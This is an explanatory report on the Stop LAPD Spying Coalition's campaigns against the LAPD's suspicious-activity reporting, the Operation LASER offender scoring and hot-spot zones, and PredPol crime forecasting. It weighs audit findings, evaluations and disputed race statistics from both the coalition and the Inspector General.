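# Community Resistance to Predictive Policing: The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition and the Refusal of Police Algorithms

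## Predictive policing and the coalition that opposed it in Los Angeles

Predictive policing is the use of data and software to forecast where crimes will occur or who will be involved in them, and to direct police accordingly. Many police departments in the United States became interested in it around 2010, and the Los Angeles Police Department (LAPD) was among the first to try it. Through most of the 2010s the department ran Operation LASER, which used a point system to list people and marked gun-crime hot spots, and PredPol, commercial software that mapped forecasts of property crime. The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, a community group based in the city's Skid Row neighborhood, campaigned to abolish both. The LAPD ended Operation LASER in April 2019 and stopped using PredPol in April 2020.

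### Forecasting places and forecasting people

At a workshop in June 2024, the criminologist David Weisburd said that the field has no precise definition of predictive policing and that people often avoid the term even for tools that plainly fit it, according to the National Academies' *Law Enforcement Use of Predictive Policing Approaches* (2024). The term usually covers two practices.

Place-based prediction means forecasting which small areas will have crime in a given period. Police in Richmond, Virginia, used a simple version in 2003. Random gunfire rose every New Year's Eve, so they used several years of records to work out where and when it was most likely, and posted officers there. Random gunfire fell by 47 percent that night, and the department saved $15,000 in staff costs. The National Institute of Justice's *Predictive Policing* (2010) presents this as a success, but the result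 comes from one night in one city, with no comparison group.

Person-based prediction means scoring or listing individuals by their supposed likelihood of offending. Chicago's Strategic Subject List used criminal records, police contacts and social ties to rank people by their risk of shooting someone or being shot. John Hollywood, a RAND Corporation researcher who evaluated the list, told the 2024 workshop that only three of Chicago's 405 homicide victims in the list's first year had appeared on it. He also said the public took it for a list of bad guys, though it included likely victims too.

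A wrong forecast about a street corner wastes a patrol's time and exposes whoever is standing there to extra police attention, while a wrong forecast about a person can affect that person for as long as the list exists.

### Why police departments wanted it

Money was one reason for predictive policing. The recession had cut city budgets, and salaries are the largest item in a police budget. In *Predictive Policing*, published in the trade magazine *Police Chief*, Beck and McCue (2009) told police managers that departments had to "do more with less" and that better use of data would help. Charlie Beck became chief of the LAPD that same month, and Colleen McCue ran a company that sold predictive analysis. They drew on the example of Walmart, which had learned from its sales data that shoppers buy duct tape, bottled water and strawberry Pop-Tarts before a big storm, and stocked its shelves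 to match. They argued that police could use data in the same way to decide where to put officers.

Crime had also been falling for years, and police chiefs wanted to know where the next improvement would come from. Beck was looking for "the thing that will take us to the next level" and firmly believed predictive policing was it. Tenner's *Predicting crimes before they are committed* quotes the remark from the *Los Angeles Times*.

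In November 2009 the National Institute of Justice, the research agency of the US Justice Department, held a three-day symposium in Los Angeles on predictive policing, with the LAPD as a partner. Tom Casady, the police chief of Lincoln, Nebraska, called the Richmond example "pretty basic stuff" that police had done for years, and thought only the amount of data was new. Others worried about civil rights. Sean Malinowski, an LAPD lieutenant, said that police would still need probable cause to arrest anyone, and the institute's account added that the methods forecast times and places, never particular people. By 2011, however, the LAPD was running Operation LASER, which listed particular people. A Justice Department official had said that "nothing should be secret", but the coalition later had to sue the LAPD for some of its records, as the Center for Health Journalism's *Reporting on the long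 shadow of the LAPD's data-driven policing programs* (2023) recounts.

Good evidence on whether predictive policing reduced crime was slow to arrive. Youngsub Lee of University College London told the 2024 workshop that he and his colleagues had reviewed 161 studies of place-based prediction. Only six were strong field tests, and their results ranged from no effect to a moderate one. The other 155 mostly used past data to measure how accurate the forecasts were, which doesn't show whether sending officers to the predicted places prevented crime.

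### Who decides about police technology in Los Angeles

The City Charter, the city's constitution, makes a board of five civilians the head of the LAPD. The mayor appoints the members of this Police Commission, which sets the department's policies. The chief of police runs the department day to day and spends its money within the city budget, subject to the Commission's instruction. The LAPD reproduces these rules in its manual, and its *Police Commission* page compares the Commission to a corporate board and the chief to a chief executive.

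The Commission ranks three candidates for chief, the mayor picks one, and the City Council confirms the choice. A chief may serve two five-year terms. The Commission can dismiss the chief, though the mayor or the Council can step in. The Council can also dismiss the chief on its own by a two-thirds vote.

The Inspector General is the Commission's investigator. The Office of the Inspector General's *Introduction to Roles and Responsibilities* (2021) explains that voters created the post in 1995, and that it sits outside the police chain of command and can open an inquiry into any part of the department. The Inspector General audits and makes recommendations, but the Commission and the chief decide whether to act on them. For example, the LA Local reported on an audit that found gang unit officers in 2023 had not consistently followed the rules on consent searches, body cameras and photographing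 people they detained.

The City Council does not manage the police, but it can pass city laws, called ordinances. A police technology in Los Angeles can therefore end if the chief drops it, the Commission orders the chief to drop it, or the Council forbids it. Only a Council ordinance would still hold if police leaders changed their minds. The balance of power between these bodies is in dispute. In June 2026, according to The Current Report (2026), the Council ordered ballot language for reform of the Charter's police provisions, and the police officers' union accused the Council of stripping the Commission of oversight power.

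### A campaign against files on lawful behavior

The coalition's first target, before police algorithms, was Suspicious Activity Reporting, a counterterrorism program under which police write up behavior that is often legal. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, a national commission concluded that agencies had failed to share information, and Congress passed a law in 2004 to make them share it. In March 2008, the LAPD issued Special Order 11, which listed 41 kinds of incident that officers should report. A revision in January 2012, Special Order 1, cut the list to 16.

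Some items on the list, such as sabotage, are crimes, but others are not. The August version, in the LAPD's *Reporting Suspicious Activity Potentially Related to Foreign or Domestic Terrorism* (2012), covers information "of a criminal or non-criminal nature", and its examples of suspicious conduct include photographing the entrances of a building, taking notes and looking through binoculars. As safeguards, the order states that the First Amendment generally protects such activities, tells officers not to report them without specific facts that point toward terrorism, and rules out race and religion as grounds for suspicion. A supervisor must approve each report before it goes to a specialist unit, which forwards those that meet the criteria to an intelligence center shared with federal agencies.

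Hamid Khan, the coalition's best-known organizer, objected that a file could rest on behavior "reasonably indicative" of planning a crime, a lower standard than the reasonable suspicion an officer needs to detain someone. Khan came to the United States from Pakistan in 1979 and, according to UCLA Luskin's *Hamid Khan*, founded and ran the South Asian Network, an immigrant organization in Southern California, from 1990 to 2010. In the interview *Police Surveillance in Los Angeles* (Khan and Ugarte, 2023), he says that he and other organizers then spent six to eight months asking homeless people, day laborers, undocumented immigrants and young people leaving detention what it meant to be a suspect. The word "privacy" was too narrow for what they heard. Open meetings began in the summer of 2011, according to The Intercept's *L.A. Activists Want to Bring Surveillance Conversation Down to Earth*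 (2016).

Khan says the founders settled in Skid Row because they wanted to look at national security from the perspective of race, poverty and the people police treat as suspects. Skid Row is a poor district of downtown Los Angeles with a large homeless population, and Khan calls it a laboratory where the police tried out license plate readers, body cameras and facial recognition. The coalition works from the offices of the Los Angeles Community Action Network, an older neighborhood organization that also receives tax-exempt donations on the coalition's behalf. According to the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition's *About Us*, most of its workers are volunteers and most of its money comes from community donations. It has also had some foundation support, and Resist's *Stop LAPD Spying Coalition* is a grantee page for the early campaign.

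The organizers also drew on the history of the LAPD's Public Disorder Intelligence Division, whose undercover officers infiltrated political groups from 1970 to 1983. Activists leaked a list of more than 200 organizations under watch, and documents from a lawsuit showed that the division had kept reports on the mayor, Tom Bradley. The Police Commission and the City Council closed the division in January 1983, and the city settled with the division's targets the next year for $1.8 million. The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition was still making the comparison in its *Verified Petition for Writ of Mandate* (2023), filed in a suit for records on how the LAPD watches social media. It argued that the department's digital files on activists appeared to "revive the functions" of the old division. Suspicious Activity Reporting only partly resembles the division's work. Both produced files on people who had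 broken no law, but the division picked its targets for their politics, which the 2012 order forbids.

More than 200 people came to a town hall in March 2012. According to the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition's *Stop LAPD Spying Campaign Town Hall a Great Success!*, they demanded that the department withdraw the orders entirely, since no revision to make them constitutional could fix them. By the coalition's count, about 70 people rallied outside police headquarters on April 10, and some 25 of them then testified to the Police Commission. They also wanted an end to iWATCH, the program through which members of the public report suspicious behavior. That August the Commission instead approved a revised order and new guidelines for intelligence gathering. Raw Story's *LAPD continues controversial anti-terrorism spying program with little oversight* reported that commissioners hardly acknowledged the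 objections.

Two audits of the program appeared in March 2013. The Office of the Inspector General's *Suspicious Activity Reporting System Audit* (2013) covered all 78 reports that the department processed between February and May 2012. The specialist unit had accepted 68 of them, including 29 about threats and eight about photography. The Inspector General agreed with all of the unit's decisions and found the department in full compliance with its order. The audit tested only compliance. The coalition asked whether the city should keep such files at all, and answered in its own report, the "People's Audit". The report's title was a twist on the police motto. The Community Resource Hub's *'To Observe and To Suspect'* (2013) summarizes its charges that the program criminalized innocent behavior, broke down trust and provoked violence. The coalition presented it as a collection of what little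 the public could find out, what it could not, and what residents thought. The report also covered predictive policing, five years before the coalition's main report on that subject.

Race was the sharpest point of dispute. In January 2015 the Inspector General released figures for a full year, during which the department took 215 reports and sent 161 to a federal database, according to KPCC's *Terrorism*. Thirty percent of the people in the forwarded reports were Black, in a city that is less than 10 percent Black. The coalition called this racial profiling. The Inspector General denied finding any evidence of it, according to the coalition's *LAPD Inspector General Absurdly Denies Evidence of Racial Profiling*. Khan says the department answered that the total was too small to be troubling. The same figures showed that members of the public had started 81 percent of the reports. That weakens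 the claim that officers were picking out Black people, but it does little to defend the program, because people's prejudices will also affect whom they report as suspicious.

In October 2013, the city's Human Relations Commission voted to hold public hearings on the program. Bluemel (2013), in *LAPDs Secret Reporting Headed for Hearings*, called the vote a change of luck for a group that the police and their commissioners had barely taken seriously.

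### Reform, refusal, abolition

When the revised order came out in 2012, the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition wrote, "We demand rescission, not revisions!" The later fights over police algorithms centered on the same distinction between rescinding a policy and revising it. Suppose a police department buys software that ranks the city's bus stops each morning by risk of robbery, and the department sends patrols to the top ten.

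Reform would keep the software but change how it is used. An outside expert might test the rankings, and the department might publish them or stop feeding in arrest records. With discontinuation, the department itself decides to stop. The chief cancels the contract, but a later chief can sign another. A ban is a legal rule. If the Council outlaws ranking places by forecast crime, the department cannot buy a replacement until the Council repeals the law. The wording of a ban matters a great deal, since an ordinance against forecasting software would not stop a sergeant from ranking places by hand.

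Refusal means rejecting a technology outright instead of negotiating the terms of its use. Residents who refuse the bus stop software would turn down seats on a panel to review it and would want it gone even if its rankings proved accurate. Abolition is the larger aim of ending policing and its surveillance altogether. An abolitionist would consider the canceled contract a small gain and would still contest the patrols and the budget behind them.

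The coalition uses refusal as a means to abolition. "We are not here to reform the system," Khan says in LSE's *Stop LAPD Spying Coalition*, and he has called reform one of the group's biggest enemies, because audits and reporting rules let a harmful program continue under a better name. A reformer would reply that residents who refuse to join a panel give up whatever they could have won there, while the patrols continue anyway.

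The LAPD never withdrew Suspicious Activity Reporting, but the number of reports fell by 91 percent, from 246 in 2015 to 22 in 2023, according to the Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Suspicious Activity Reports 2022* (2024). The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition's *Organizing against and exposing LAPD's use of data to criminalize communities* credits the group's organizing with contributing to the decline. The official review suggests other causes, including a January 2020 rule requiring officers to consult the specialist unit before writing a report. That rule cannot explain most of the drop, because reports had already fallen to 73 in 2019. Years of public pressure may well have made officers and supervisors warier, but nobody has shown that it did. Photography stayed on the list of suspicious behaviors, which the 2020 rules expanded from 16 to 18, and it figured in six of the 29 reports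 the department upheld in 2022 and 2023.

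## Operation LASER: scoring people and marking zones

Operation LASER began with federal money. In 2009 the Bureau of Justice Assistance, part of the US Justice Department, offered ten police agencies grants to try new ways of reducing crime, and each agency had to choose a research partner. The LAPD chose Justice & Security Strategies, the consulting firm of the criminologist Craig Uchida, which helped design the program and then evaluated it. Two grants brought in about $900,000, of which $413,000 went to the firm. The Los Angeles Police Commission's Office of the Inspector General reported these figures in its *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019), the audit that the coalition's campaign had prompted.

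The program started in September 2011 in Newton, south of downtown, one of the LAPD's 21 districts, or Areas. Newton had about 150,000 residents, 44 documented gangs and the third-highest number of gun crimes in the city. The Bureau of Justice Assistance's *The Los Angeles Smart Policing Initiative*, which Uchida wrote with colleagues from the firm and the LAPD, attributes the choice to the gun crime, the gangs, a newly promoted captain who was open to using data, and the small amount of earlier research on the area. Three more Areas joined in 2015, and by 2018 the program covered 16 of the 21.

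LASER stands for Los Angeles Strategic Extraction and Restoration. Its designers compared it to laser surgery, which doctors use to "remove tumors or improve eyesight". Police would diagnose an area, work out who was committing the violence, and remove those people with as little harm as possible to everyone else. The designers meant the comparison to convey restraint, and their plan ruled out task forces and flooding a neighborhood with patrols. But the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition concluded in *Co-optation and Counterinsurgency in Surveillance Reform* that the police regarded the people they scored as tumors.

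### From police records to a list of twelve

The person-based half of LASER was the Chronic Offender Program. Each Area had a small team, which in Newton began as two officers and an analyst. The team read the day's arrest reports, crime reports and field interview cards, the forms officers fill in about people they stop and question. When a name came up in connection with violence or a gun, the team could do a "work-up" on that person.

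For the work-up, an analyst used software from the data company Palantir, which lets police search many databases at once, including arrests, field interviews and license plate readers. A profile that had taken about an hour now took three to five minutes. Uchida told *Wired* that speed mattered because officers in the Newton area were stopping around 100 people a day, more than the analysts could process. In The Appeal's *The LAPD Has a New Surveillance Formula, Powered by Palantir*, a Palantir spokesperson says that people, not the software, chose the names.

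The analyst then added up points. The department changed two of the five rules in 2017.

| Factor | Original rules | 2017 rules |
|---|---|---|
| Gang member | 5 points | 5 points |
| On parole or probation | 5 points | 5 points |
| Guns | 5 points for any past arrest with a handgun | 5 points for each gun incident in the last two years |
| Violence | 5 points for any violent crime on the person's record | 5 points for each violent-crime arrest in the last two years |
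| "Quality police contacts" | 1 point each over the last two years | 1 point each over the last two years |

Under the original rules, a man on probation whom police list as a gang member and who has had six quality contacts scores 5 + 5 + 6 = 16. A man with one handgun arrest and one violent crime on his record scores 5 + 5 = 10. The first man ranks higher, though he has no points for a handgun arrest or a violent crime.

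The 2017 rules put more weight on recent, repeated violence. The second man would score 20 and overtake the first if he had three violent-crime arrests and one gun incident in the past two years, but he would score zero if his arrests were older than that. The Appeal described the new formula as broader, and it was in that points could now accumulate without limit, but it also disregarded old records. Both versions relied on arrests. The Inspector General noted that the department's guidance did not explain how to treat an arrest that prosecutors had rejected or that ended without a conviction.

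The twelve people with the most points went on the Area's list of Chronic Offenders once its commanding officer approved. From 2017, the Area also kept five to ten back-ups to replace anyone on the list who went to jail. Every Area was supposed to list at least twelve people, regardless of how much violence it had. The Inspector General later recommended that the department drop any minimum.

John Hollywood, the RAND researcher, thought it debatable whether adding up points like this is prediction, since LASER combined a simple score with officers' judgment. But the sociologist Sarah Brayne, who did field research inside the LAPD, counts the program as predictive policing. Both spoke at the workshop covered in the National Academies' *Person-Based Predictive Policing* (2025). The 2012 account of the program describes the factors as known risks but reports no test of the weights.

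Gamero and Swatt (2013), in *Smart Policing in Los Angeles*, a presentation by an LAPD officer and the firm's statistician, counted arrests among the first 125 people on the Newton list. By June 2012, 60 of the 88 people with higher scores had been arrested (68 percent), as had 27 of the 37 with lower scores (73 percent). The comparison is rough because the numbers are small and an arrest depends on police attention as well as on conduct. But officers gave the top scorers extra surveillance, which should have raised their arrest rate. On this evidence, the score did little to identify the people on the list most likely to be arrested.

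### The bulletin and the knock on the door

For each person on the list, the analyst produced a Chronic Offender Bulletin. It included a booking photograph, home address, date of birth, arrest history, gang affiliation, vehicles and recent police contacts. Officers could read it in their patrol cars. The approved template opened with a warning that the person was not wanted and that the bulletin alone gave no grounds to detain or arrest anyone.

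The commanding officer then assigned a unit to follow up. The department recommended four steps: sending a letter, checking for outstanding warrants, checking that the person was complying with parole or probation, and knocking on the person's door to describe services that might help. Some letters told people the department had identified them as having repeated arrests. Officers reported back every two weeks.

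The instructions on stops were loose. Under the 2017 checklist, officers could stop a Chronic Offender they saw, interview him and let him go. The checklist added that "in many situations" stops should be constitutional and legal. The Inspector General objected that the law applies to every stop. One Area's bulletins went further and instructed officers to stop the person. The Area later changed this line to advise officers to "develop reasonable suspicion to do so". Brayne told The Appeal how officers explained the bulletins to her: "Go talk to them, and you might catch them doing something".

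Civil liberties lawyers objected to the files as well as the stops. According to Prison Legal News, Peter Bibring of the American Civil Liberties Union argued that LASER amounted to keeping intelligence files on people who might commit crimes, in violation of federal law. He also compared it to the scandal that had closed the LAPD's old intelligence division.

LASER varied widely from one Area to the next. When the Inspector General's staff visited eight Areas, they found that five chose people on informal recommendations from officers and that two did not use the points. Three listed people whose only arrests were for property crime. Four sent letters, two did no follow-up, and in another, patrol officers tried to contact people every day. Local staff often had sensible reasons for departing from the plan, and some had stopped circulating bulletins because residents objected. Still, the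 audit makes it hard to say that a single formula decided whom the police pursued. In much of the city, an officer's opinion decided this, and the analyst might then enter a score to fit the database.

### How being stopped could raise a score

The most criticized factor, police contact, was worth the fewest points. Brayne explained at the workshop that the original formula had identified too many people to be useful, so the department added a point for each contact to help rank them. Police could therefore raise someone's score by stopping them, and a higher score made another stop more likely.

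The first man, with 16 points, makes the list, and officers learn his face, his car and the corners where he spends time. Over the next two months they stop him four times and find nothing. If each stop counts as a quality contact, he has 20 points at the next ranking and passes someone with 18, although he has done nothing new. This is a feedback loop, because police return to the same person based on records they created themselves.

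The coalition's Jamie Garcia described the rule in the same way in *LAPD not giving up on data-driven policing*, a CBS News report. She said each field interview card was worth a point, so anyone officers had orders to find could hardly get off the list. LAPD personnel gave the Inspector General a much narrower definition, under which a field interview counted only if the underlying incident involved a gun. On that definition, a stop for a broken taillight would add nothing to the man's score, and his original six contacts would look more like evidence of danger.

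No document that the department gave the Inspector General defined a quality contact, so analysts had to rely on what they had heard. The scores suggest that some analysts counted generously. Most people with detailed records had fewer than five contacts, and nearly 10 percent had none, but several had between 20 and 45. Forty-five gun-related interviews in two years would mean one about every 16 days, which is hard to believe for someone who was not in custody. The audit does not establish how often ordinary stops earned points, but the feedback loop probably affected a minority of the people on the list.

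Other evidence shows how concentrated stops could be. The Appeal found a 2011 profile of a man whom police had stopped twice in one day on four occasions in six weeks. In a survey of 300 residents that the coalition published in 2018, 76 percent reported that police never stopped them, while 2 percent, about six people, reported at least 11 stops a week, according to The Intercept (2018). Six people are too few to support a citywide estimate, but their answers fit Garcia's argument, in an interview with WOSU Public Media (2018), that police contact is more likely where patrols are already heavy. Dennis Kato, an LAPD deputy chief, replied in the same report that data-driven policing had the opposite effect, because arrests in the city had fallen along with crime. The fall in arrests answers a charge that police were arresting more people overall, but it doesn't show whether they kept returning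 to the same people.

People also had difficulty getting off the list. "If they don't get stopped, they stop being on the list," Kato told The Intercept. He acknowledged this was not an ideal system. The department did not notify people when it removed them. Brayne understood that two years without police contact were enough for removal. Uchida said analysts could remove people who had committed no crime in six months but did not have to. The department's written guidance had no rule on removal except for people in custody.

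The department eventually accepted part of the criticism. While revising the program in 2018 and 2019, it proposed removing gang membership and quality contacts from the selection rules and letting people appeal. According to the Los Angeles Times (2019), it had already stopped issuing the lists in August 2018. It ended the rest of LASER in April 2019.

### Zones, Anchor Points and dosage

The place-based half of LASER worked more like an ordinary crime map. Analysts plotted violent and gun-related incidents, and the software shaded the map from white for an isolated incident to scarlet for a dense cluster. An analyst drew a box around the densest clusters, favoring busy commercial streets, and the commanding officer accepted, changed or rejected it. An approved box became a LASER Zone for at least nine months. In Newton, the team drew four zones along business corridors and reused the boundary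 of an existing anti-gang project for the fifth. By December 2018, the city had 40 zones.

Officers also marked Anchor Points, specific places they believed were connected to nearby crimes. They chose these from experience, without a formula. Most were shops and restaurants, but the lists also included parks, a school, a homeless shelter and two homeless encampments. The department's materials suggested remedies such as evictions, new license conditions or changes to lighting and layout. Evictions and permit changes generally did not appear in the database. Officers recorded 766 activities at Anchor Points. Directed patrols and foot patrols were the most common, and 82 of the activities included an arrest.

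Officers were supposed to spend time in the zones between radio calls so that people would see them. A device in most patrol cars reported when the car entered and left, and the LAPD called the total time "dosage", another medical word. In 2018 it recorded 138,498 hours, just over half of them from empty parked cars. The department defended counting these cars by arguing that even a parked police car deters crime. But three of the zones contained police buildings, and cars parked there accounted for up to a third of all recorded hours.

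Excluding parked cars, police vehicles spent an average of 4.6 hours a day in each zone, largely answering calls. Stops and other activity that officers initiated came to only a little more than one event a day per zone, lasting about half an hour. The coalition describes much more intrusive policing. Architecture of Surveillance's *Operation LASER*, an online guide to the coalition's research, lists pre-emptive stops, license plate scans of whole neighborhoods, helicopter patrols and the tracking of listed people as tactics that the zones served to justify. Both accounts may be partly right, because the audit measured time in patrol cars, which would miss a helicopter or a plate reader, and its averages do not show how much attention particular corners received.

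The coalition also disputes how the police chose the zones. It says the program's architects matched crime reports to the demographics of streets and proposed targeting areas with a higher share of Black residents. The Inspector General says the police chose the zones by gun-crime history alone. Even without data on race, maps of past gun crime would lead police to many of the same neighborhoods, with much the same effect on residents.

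### Whether LASER reduced violence

The claim that the LAPD and the firm repeated most often was that homicides in Newton fell from 36 in 2011 to 16 in 2012, a drop of 56 percent. The firm was still using the figure in a January 2018 summary. The counts are not in dispute, but they are weak evidence for LASER because they compare one year with the next in one Area, and the program was already running for the last four months of 2011. Uchida and Swatt (2013) themselves point out in *Operation LASER and the Effectiveness of Hotspot Patrol* that homicides across Los Angeles had fallen from 1,092 in 1992 to 298 in 2012.

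The firm also ran a better test, called an interrupted time series. The researchers took monthly crime counts for Newton from January 2006, calculated the trend before September 2011, and checked whether later months departed from it. They did the same for 18 other Areas, leaving out two where the LAPD was then trying PredPol. If crime had dropped everywhere, the cause would probably have been something other than LASER.

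In data through June 2012, violent crime in Newton fell by an additional 5.4 crimes a month, and homicides by an additional 22.6 percent a month. Robbery also fell faster than before. The drop in serious gun crime, the program's main target, was not statistically significant. The other Areas did not show the same pattern, apart from four results that the researchers dismissed as statistical artifacts. The 2012 report called these findings strong evidence that LASER had caused the declines.

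When Gamero and Swatt extended the analysis by six months, to December 2012, the declines in homicide and robbery were no longer statistically significant. In August 2012 homicide had reached its highest point since the program began, and robbery did the same in September. Violent crime as a whole still showed a decline, but it had shrunk to about two crimes a month. The same presentation opened with the 56 percent drop in homicides. At 16 deaths a year, a few killings in one month can shift the trend line, and a comparison of annual totals hides this.

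Uchida and Swatt then looked at much smaller areas, the city's 1,135 reporting districts. Every district in Newton had the Chronic Offender Program, but only some also had the extra patrols, so the researchers could compare them with each other and with districts elsewhere. Gun crime fell by an additional 7.2 percent a month over ten months in districts with both, according to the Evidence-Based Policing Matrix's *Neighborhood*, a summary from a university database of police research. In districts with the program alone, it fell by 2 percent, a decline that was not statistically significant, according to the companion entry, *Individuals*.

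This study is the best evidence in LASER's favor, but it suggests only that the patrols helped and gives no support for scoring people without them. The list may have helped on the streets that also had extra patrols, but the study could not show this because no street had the patrols without the list. The data again ended in June 2012, before the rise that had undone the earlier findings on homicide and robbery. The firm that ran the study had also helped design the program and was under contract to support it. That does not make the results wrong, but the Inspector General knew of no other studies of Newton or of the 15 Areas that joined later.

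In a simpler comparison, the Inspector General found that between 2017 and 2018 dosage rose by 5 percent, while violent crime fell by 5 percent in the zones and 4 percent outside them. The zones did better than the rest of the Area in seven of 13 Areas, and the same or worse in the other six. More police time did not reliably go with less crime. In the last quarter of 2018, dosage was 17 percent lower than a year before, yet violent crime in the zones was also 9 percent lower. The Inspector General did not control for anything else that might affect crime and warned against strong conclusions. If the zones had an effect by then, it was too small or too uneven to detect in the department's data.

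There was also disagreement about what counted as success. LASER began as a program to extract offenders, which succeeds when police arrest people on the list. It drifted toward deterring them, which succeeds when police have no reason to arrest them. Some Areas seemed to use the list only to keep track of people. By June 2012, police had arrested 70 percent of the people on the first Newton list, which was a success for extraction but a failure for deterrence.

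### Who was on the list

The Chronic Offender database listed 637 people when the department suspended it in August 2018, with 234 marked active and 403 inactive. A checkbox changed a person's status, but the database did not record the date of the change, so the Inspector General could not establish how long anyone had been a Chronic Offender.

The database showed no points for 112 of the 637 people. The Inspector General attributed this to Areas that chose people by referral and never calculated a score. Only 255 people had points broken down by category. Of these, 44 percent had at most one arrest for a violent crime, and about half had no gun-related arrest.

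Those figures became the most damaging in the audit, but the 44 percent may overstate how many people had so few violent arrests. The Inspector General calculated arrests by dividing a person's violent-crime points by five, and the 2017 rules gave points only for the previous two years, so someone with a longer history could appear with one arrest or none. Still, the program was supposed to find the dozen most violent people in each Area, and many of the people it selected scored little or nothing on its own measure of recent violence. A closer check of 101 active cases also found people who were already in custody, people with only non-violent arrests, and points that seemed too high or too low.

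The effects of being on the list also varied. Almost 30 percent of people in the database had no recorded follow-up. When officers tried to carry out parole or probation checks or make contact, they failed to find the person about 70 percent of the time. The Inspector General therefore concluded that the direct impact on most people was limited, but acknowledged that for about half the entries it was impossible to tell whether LASER had prompted the activity. Only one of the complaints on file appeared to arise from a person's selection. The department did not have to tell people they were on the list, so few were in a position to complain about it.

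### Two counts of race

The coalition and the Inspector General give different figures for who LASER targeted. The coalition's essay reports that nearly half of the people targeted were Black, and that one fifth of the people the LAPD labeled chronic offenders had no prior arrest or police contact. In the Inspector General's audit, 31 percent of active Chronic Offenders were Black, 53 percent were Latino and 15 percent were white.

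The two counts probably cover different people. The database had no field for race, so the Inspector General's staff looked it up, but only for the 233 active cases left after they removed a duplicate, not for the 403 inactive ones. The database also lacks some early records, because the department created it in 2017 and did not transfer all of the earlier ones. The coalition's essay does not identify its dataset. Stop LAPD Spying Coalition's *Automating Banishment* (2022) explains that its account of the two programs is based on records the group obtained and analyzed after the programs ended. Those records may cover the inactive cases, or lists from the early years, when LASER ran in Newton and then in three other South Los Angeles Areas.

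If the coalition is right that 48 percent of everyone in the database was Black, then about 58 percent of the inactive group must have been Black, almost double the share among active cases. That is possible for a program that began in South Los Angeles and spread outward, but neither side has published the count that would confirm it.

The coalition's "one fifth" figure is harder to defend. In the audit, 112 people, or 18 percent of the database, had zero points. If the figure comes from there, the coalition misread it, because a zero usually meant that nobody had calculated a score, and the person could still have had arrests. If it comes from other records, the coalition would need to show them. The sounder criticism is that the police put 112 people on a list of supposedly dangerous offenders with no recorded score to justify it.

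The two sides also disagree about what to compare the list with. The coalition compares it with the city's population, and since Black people are less than a tenth of residents, they are heavily overrepresented by either count. The Inspector General compared it with the 82,808 arrests the LAPD made for serious violent crimes between 2012 and 2018. Black people accounted for 34 percent of those arrests and Latinos for 49 percent, roughly matching the list. Garcia's objection to field interviews applies here too, because arrests also reflect where police patrol and whom they suspect. The objection is weaker for murder and robbery, where an investigation usually starts with a victim, than it would be for drug possession. It is stronger for a list that sometimes included people with no violent arrests. The match suggests that LASER did not add to the racial disparity already present in violent-crime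 arrests, but it cannot show that the disparity was fair.

### The killings of 2016

The coalition's most serious charge is that LASER led to deaths. It writes that in six months of 2016, the LAPD killed six men and boys in or around LASER Zones. All six were Black or Latino, four were teenagers, and police shot four of them in the back. That year the department shot and killed 19 people, the most of any police agency in the country, according to *Guardian* figures reported by LAist.

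The coalition's essay does not name the six, and one case from that year shows how hard it is to test the link. In February, police fatally shot 16-year-old José Méndez after stopping him in a stolen car in Boyle Heights, and they recovered a gun at the scene, L.A. Weekly reported. Boyle Heights is in the Hollenbeck Area, which joined LASER in 2016, though the audit does not give the month. The stop could have happened without the program, or because a patrol was building up dosage in a zone.

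The Inspector General's audit found one lesser use of force that appeared to be connected with LASER, and no connected case in the most serious category, which includes police shootings. But the search covered only the 637 people in the Chronic Offender database, so it would have missed a teenager who was never on that list and whom police shot while patrolling a zone. The coalition was writing about places, so neither finding disproves the other.

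The coalition's figures show that police killed people where LASER was operating, but not that LASER caused the deaths. The department drew its zones around the densest gun crime in the city, where police shootings would be more common with or without the program. The phrase "in or around" also leaves unclear how far from a zone a death could be and still count. To test whether LASER contributed to the deaths, a researcher would need the 2016 zone maps and the orders officers were following on the day of each shooting, and would have to compare the zones with similar streets outside them. The LAPD's *Categorical Use of Force 2016* lists incidents only by Area and date. The coalition asked the department for more zone maps in November 2018 and was still waiting for them when CBS News reported on LASER's end.

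## PredPol: forecasting where property crime will happen

The LAPD began using PredPol in 2011 in its Foothill Area, in the San Fernando Valley, the same year it launched Operation LASER in Newton. PredPol marked small boxes on a map where property crime seemed most likely over the next 12 hours, and officers drove to them when they had no calls to answer. It kept no list of people. The software grew out of research that the LAPD took part in at the University of California, Los Angeles. Two of the researchers, the anthropologist Jeffrey Brantingham and the mathematician George Mohler, founded a company in 2012 to sell it. By 2019 every Area in the city could use the software, and the company was providing it to the LAPD for free.

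### How the forecast works

Some kinds of crime follow a pattern similar to that of earthquakes. After an earthquake, more are likely nearby, and the risk fades with time. Likewise, a thief who finds unlocked cars on one street may well return the next week. The survey *A Review of Self-Exciting Spatio-Temporal Point Processes and Their Applications* (2017) explains that statisticians can treat these later crimes as "aftershocks" of the first.

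PredPol divides a city into square boxes and calculates a crime rate for each:

λ(t) = μ + Σ θω·exp(−ω(t − tᵢ))

The result, λ(t), is the forecast number of crimes per day in the box at time t. The background rate, μ, reflects how much crime the box has had over a long period. Each tᵢ is the date of an earlier crime there, and the sum adds a contribution from each one. The number θ is how many further crimes one crime sets off on average. The number ω sets how quickly this effect fades, so if ω is 0.1 per day, it halves about every seven days.

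Suppose two boxes have a background rate of 0.02 crimes a day, or one every 50 days, with θ at 0.3 and ω at 0.1. One has had no recent crime, so its rate stays at 0.02. The other had thefts 2 and 10 days ago. The recent theft adds 0.3 × 0.1 × exp(−0.2), or about 0.025, and the older one adds 0.3 × 0.1 × exp(−1), or about 0.011. Together with the background rate, the total is about 0.056, nearly three times the rate of the quiet box. If nothing more happens for a month, it falls to about 0.022.

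A rate of 0.056 crimes per day means only about one crime every 18 days. Over a 12-hour shift, the chance of a crime in that box is below 3 percent. Even in a box near the top of the ranking, there will usually be no crime while the forecast lasts.

The software estimates μ, θ and ω from past crimes by calculating how likely it is that each crime was part of the background or was set off by an earlier one. If a third theft happened today in the busier box, there would be a 36 percent chance that it was part of the background, a 44 percent chance that the theft 2 days ago set it off, and a 20 percent chance that the theft 10 days ago did. The software does this for every crime in the data, uses the totals to revise the three numbers, and repeats the process until they stop changing.

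PredPol's forecasts use only the type, place and time of each crime. The company argued that leaving out race "eliminates the possibility for privacy or civil rights violations", as quoted in an investigation by the technology news outlet The Markup (2021). Critics replied that the places and times come from police records, which reflect where police have been.

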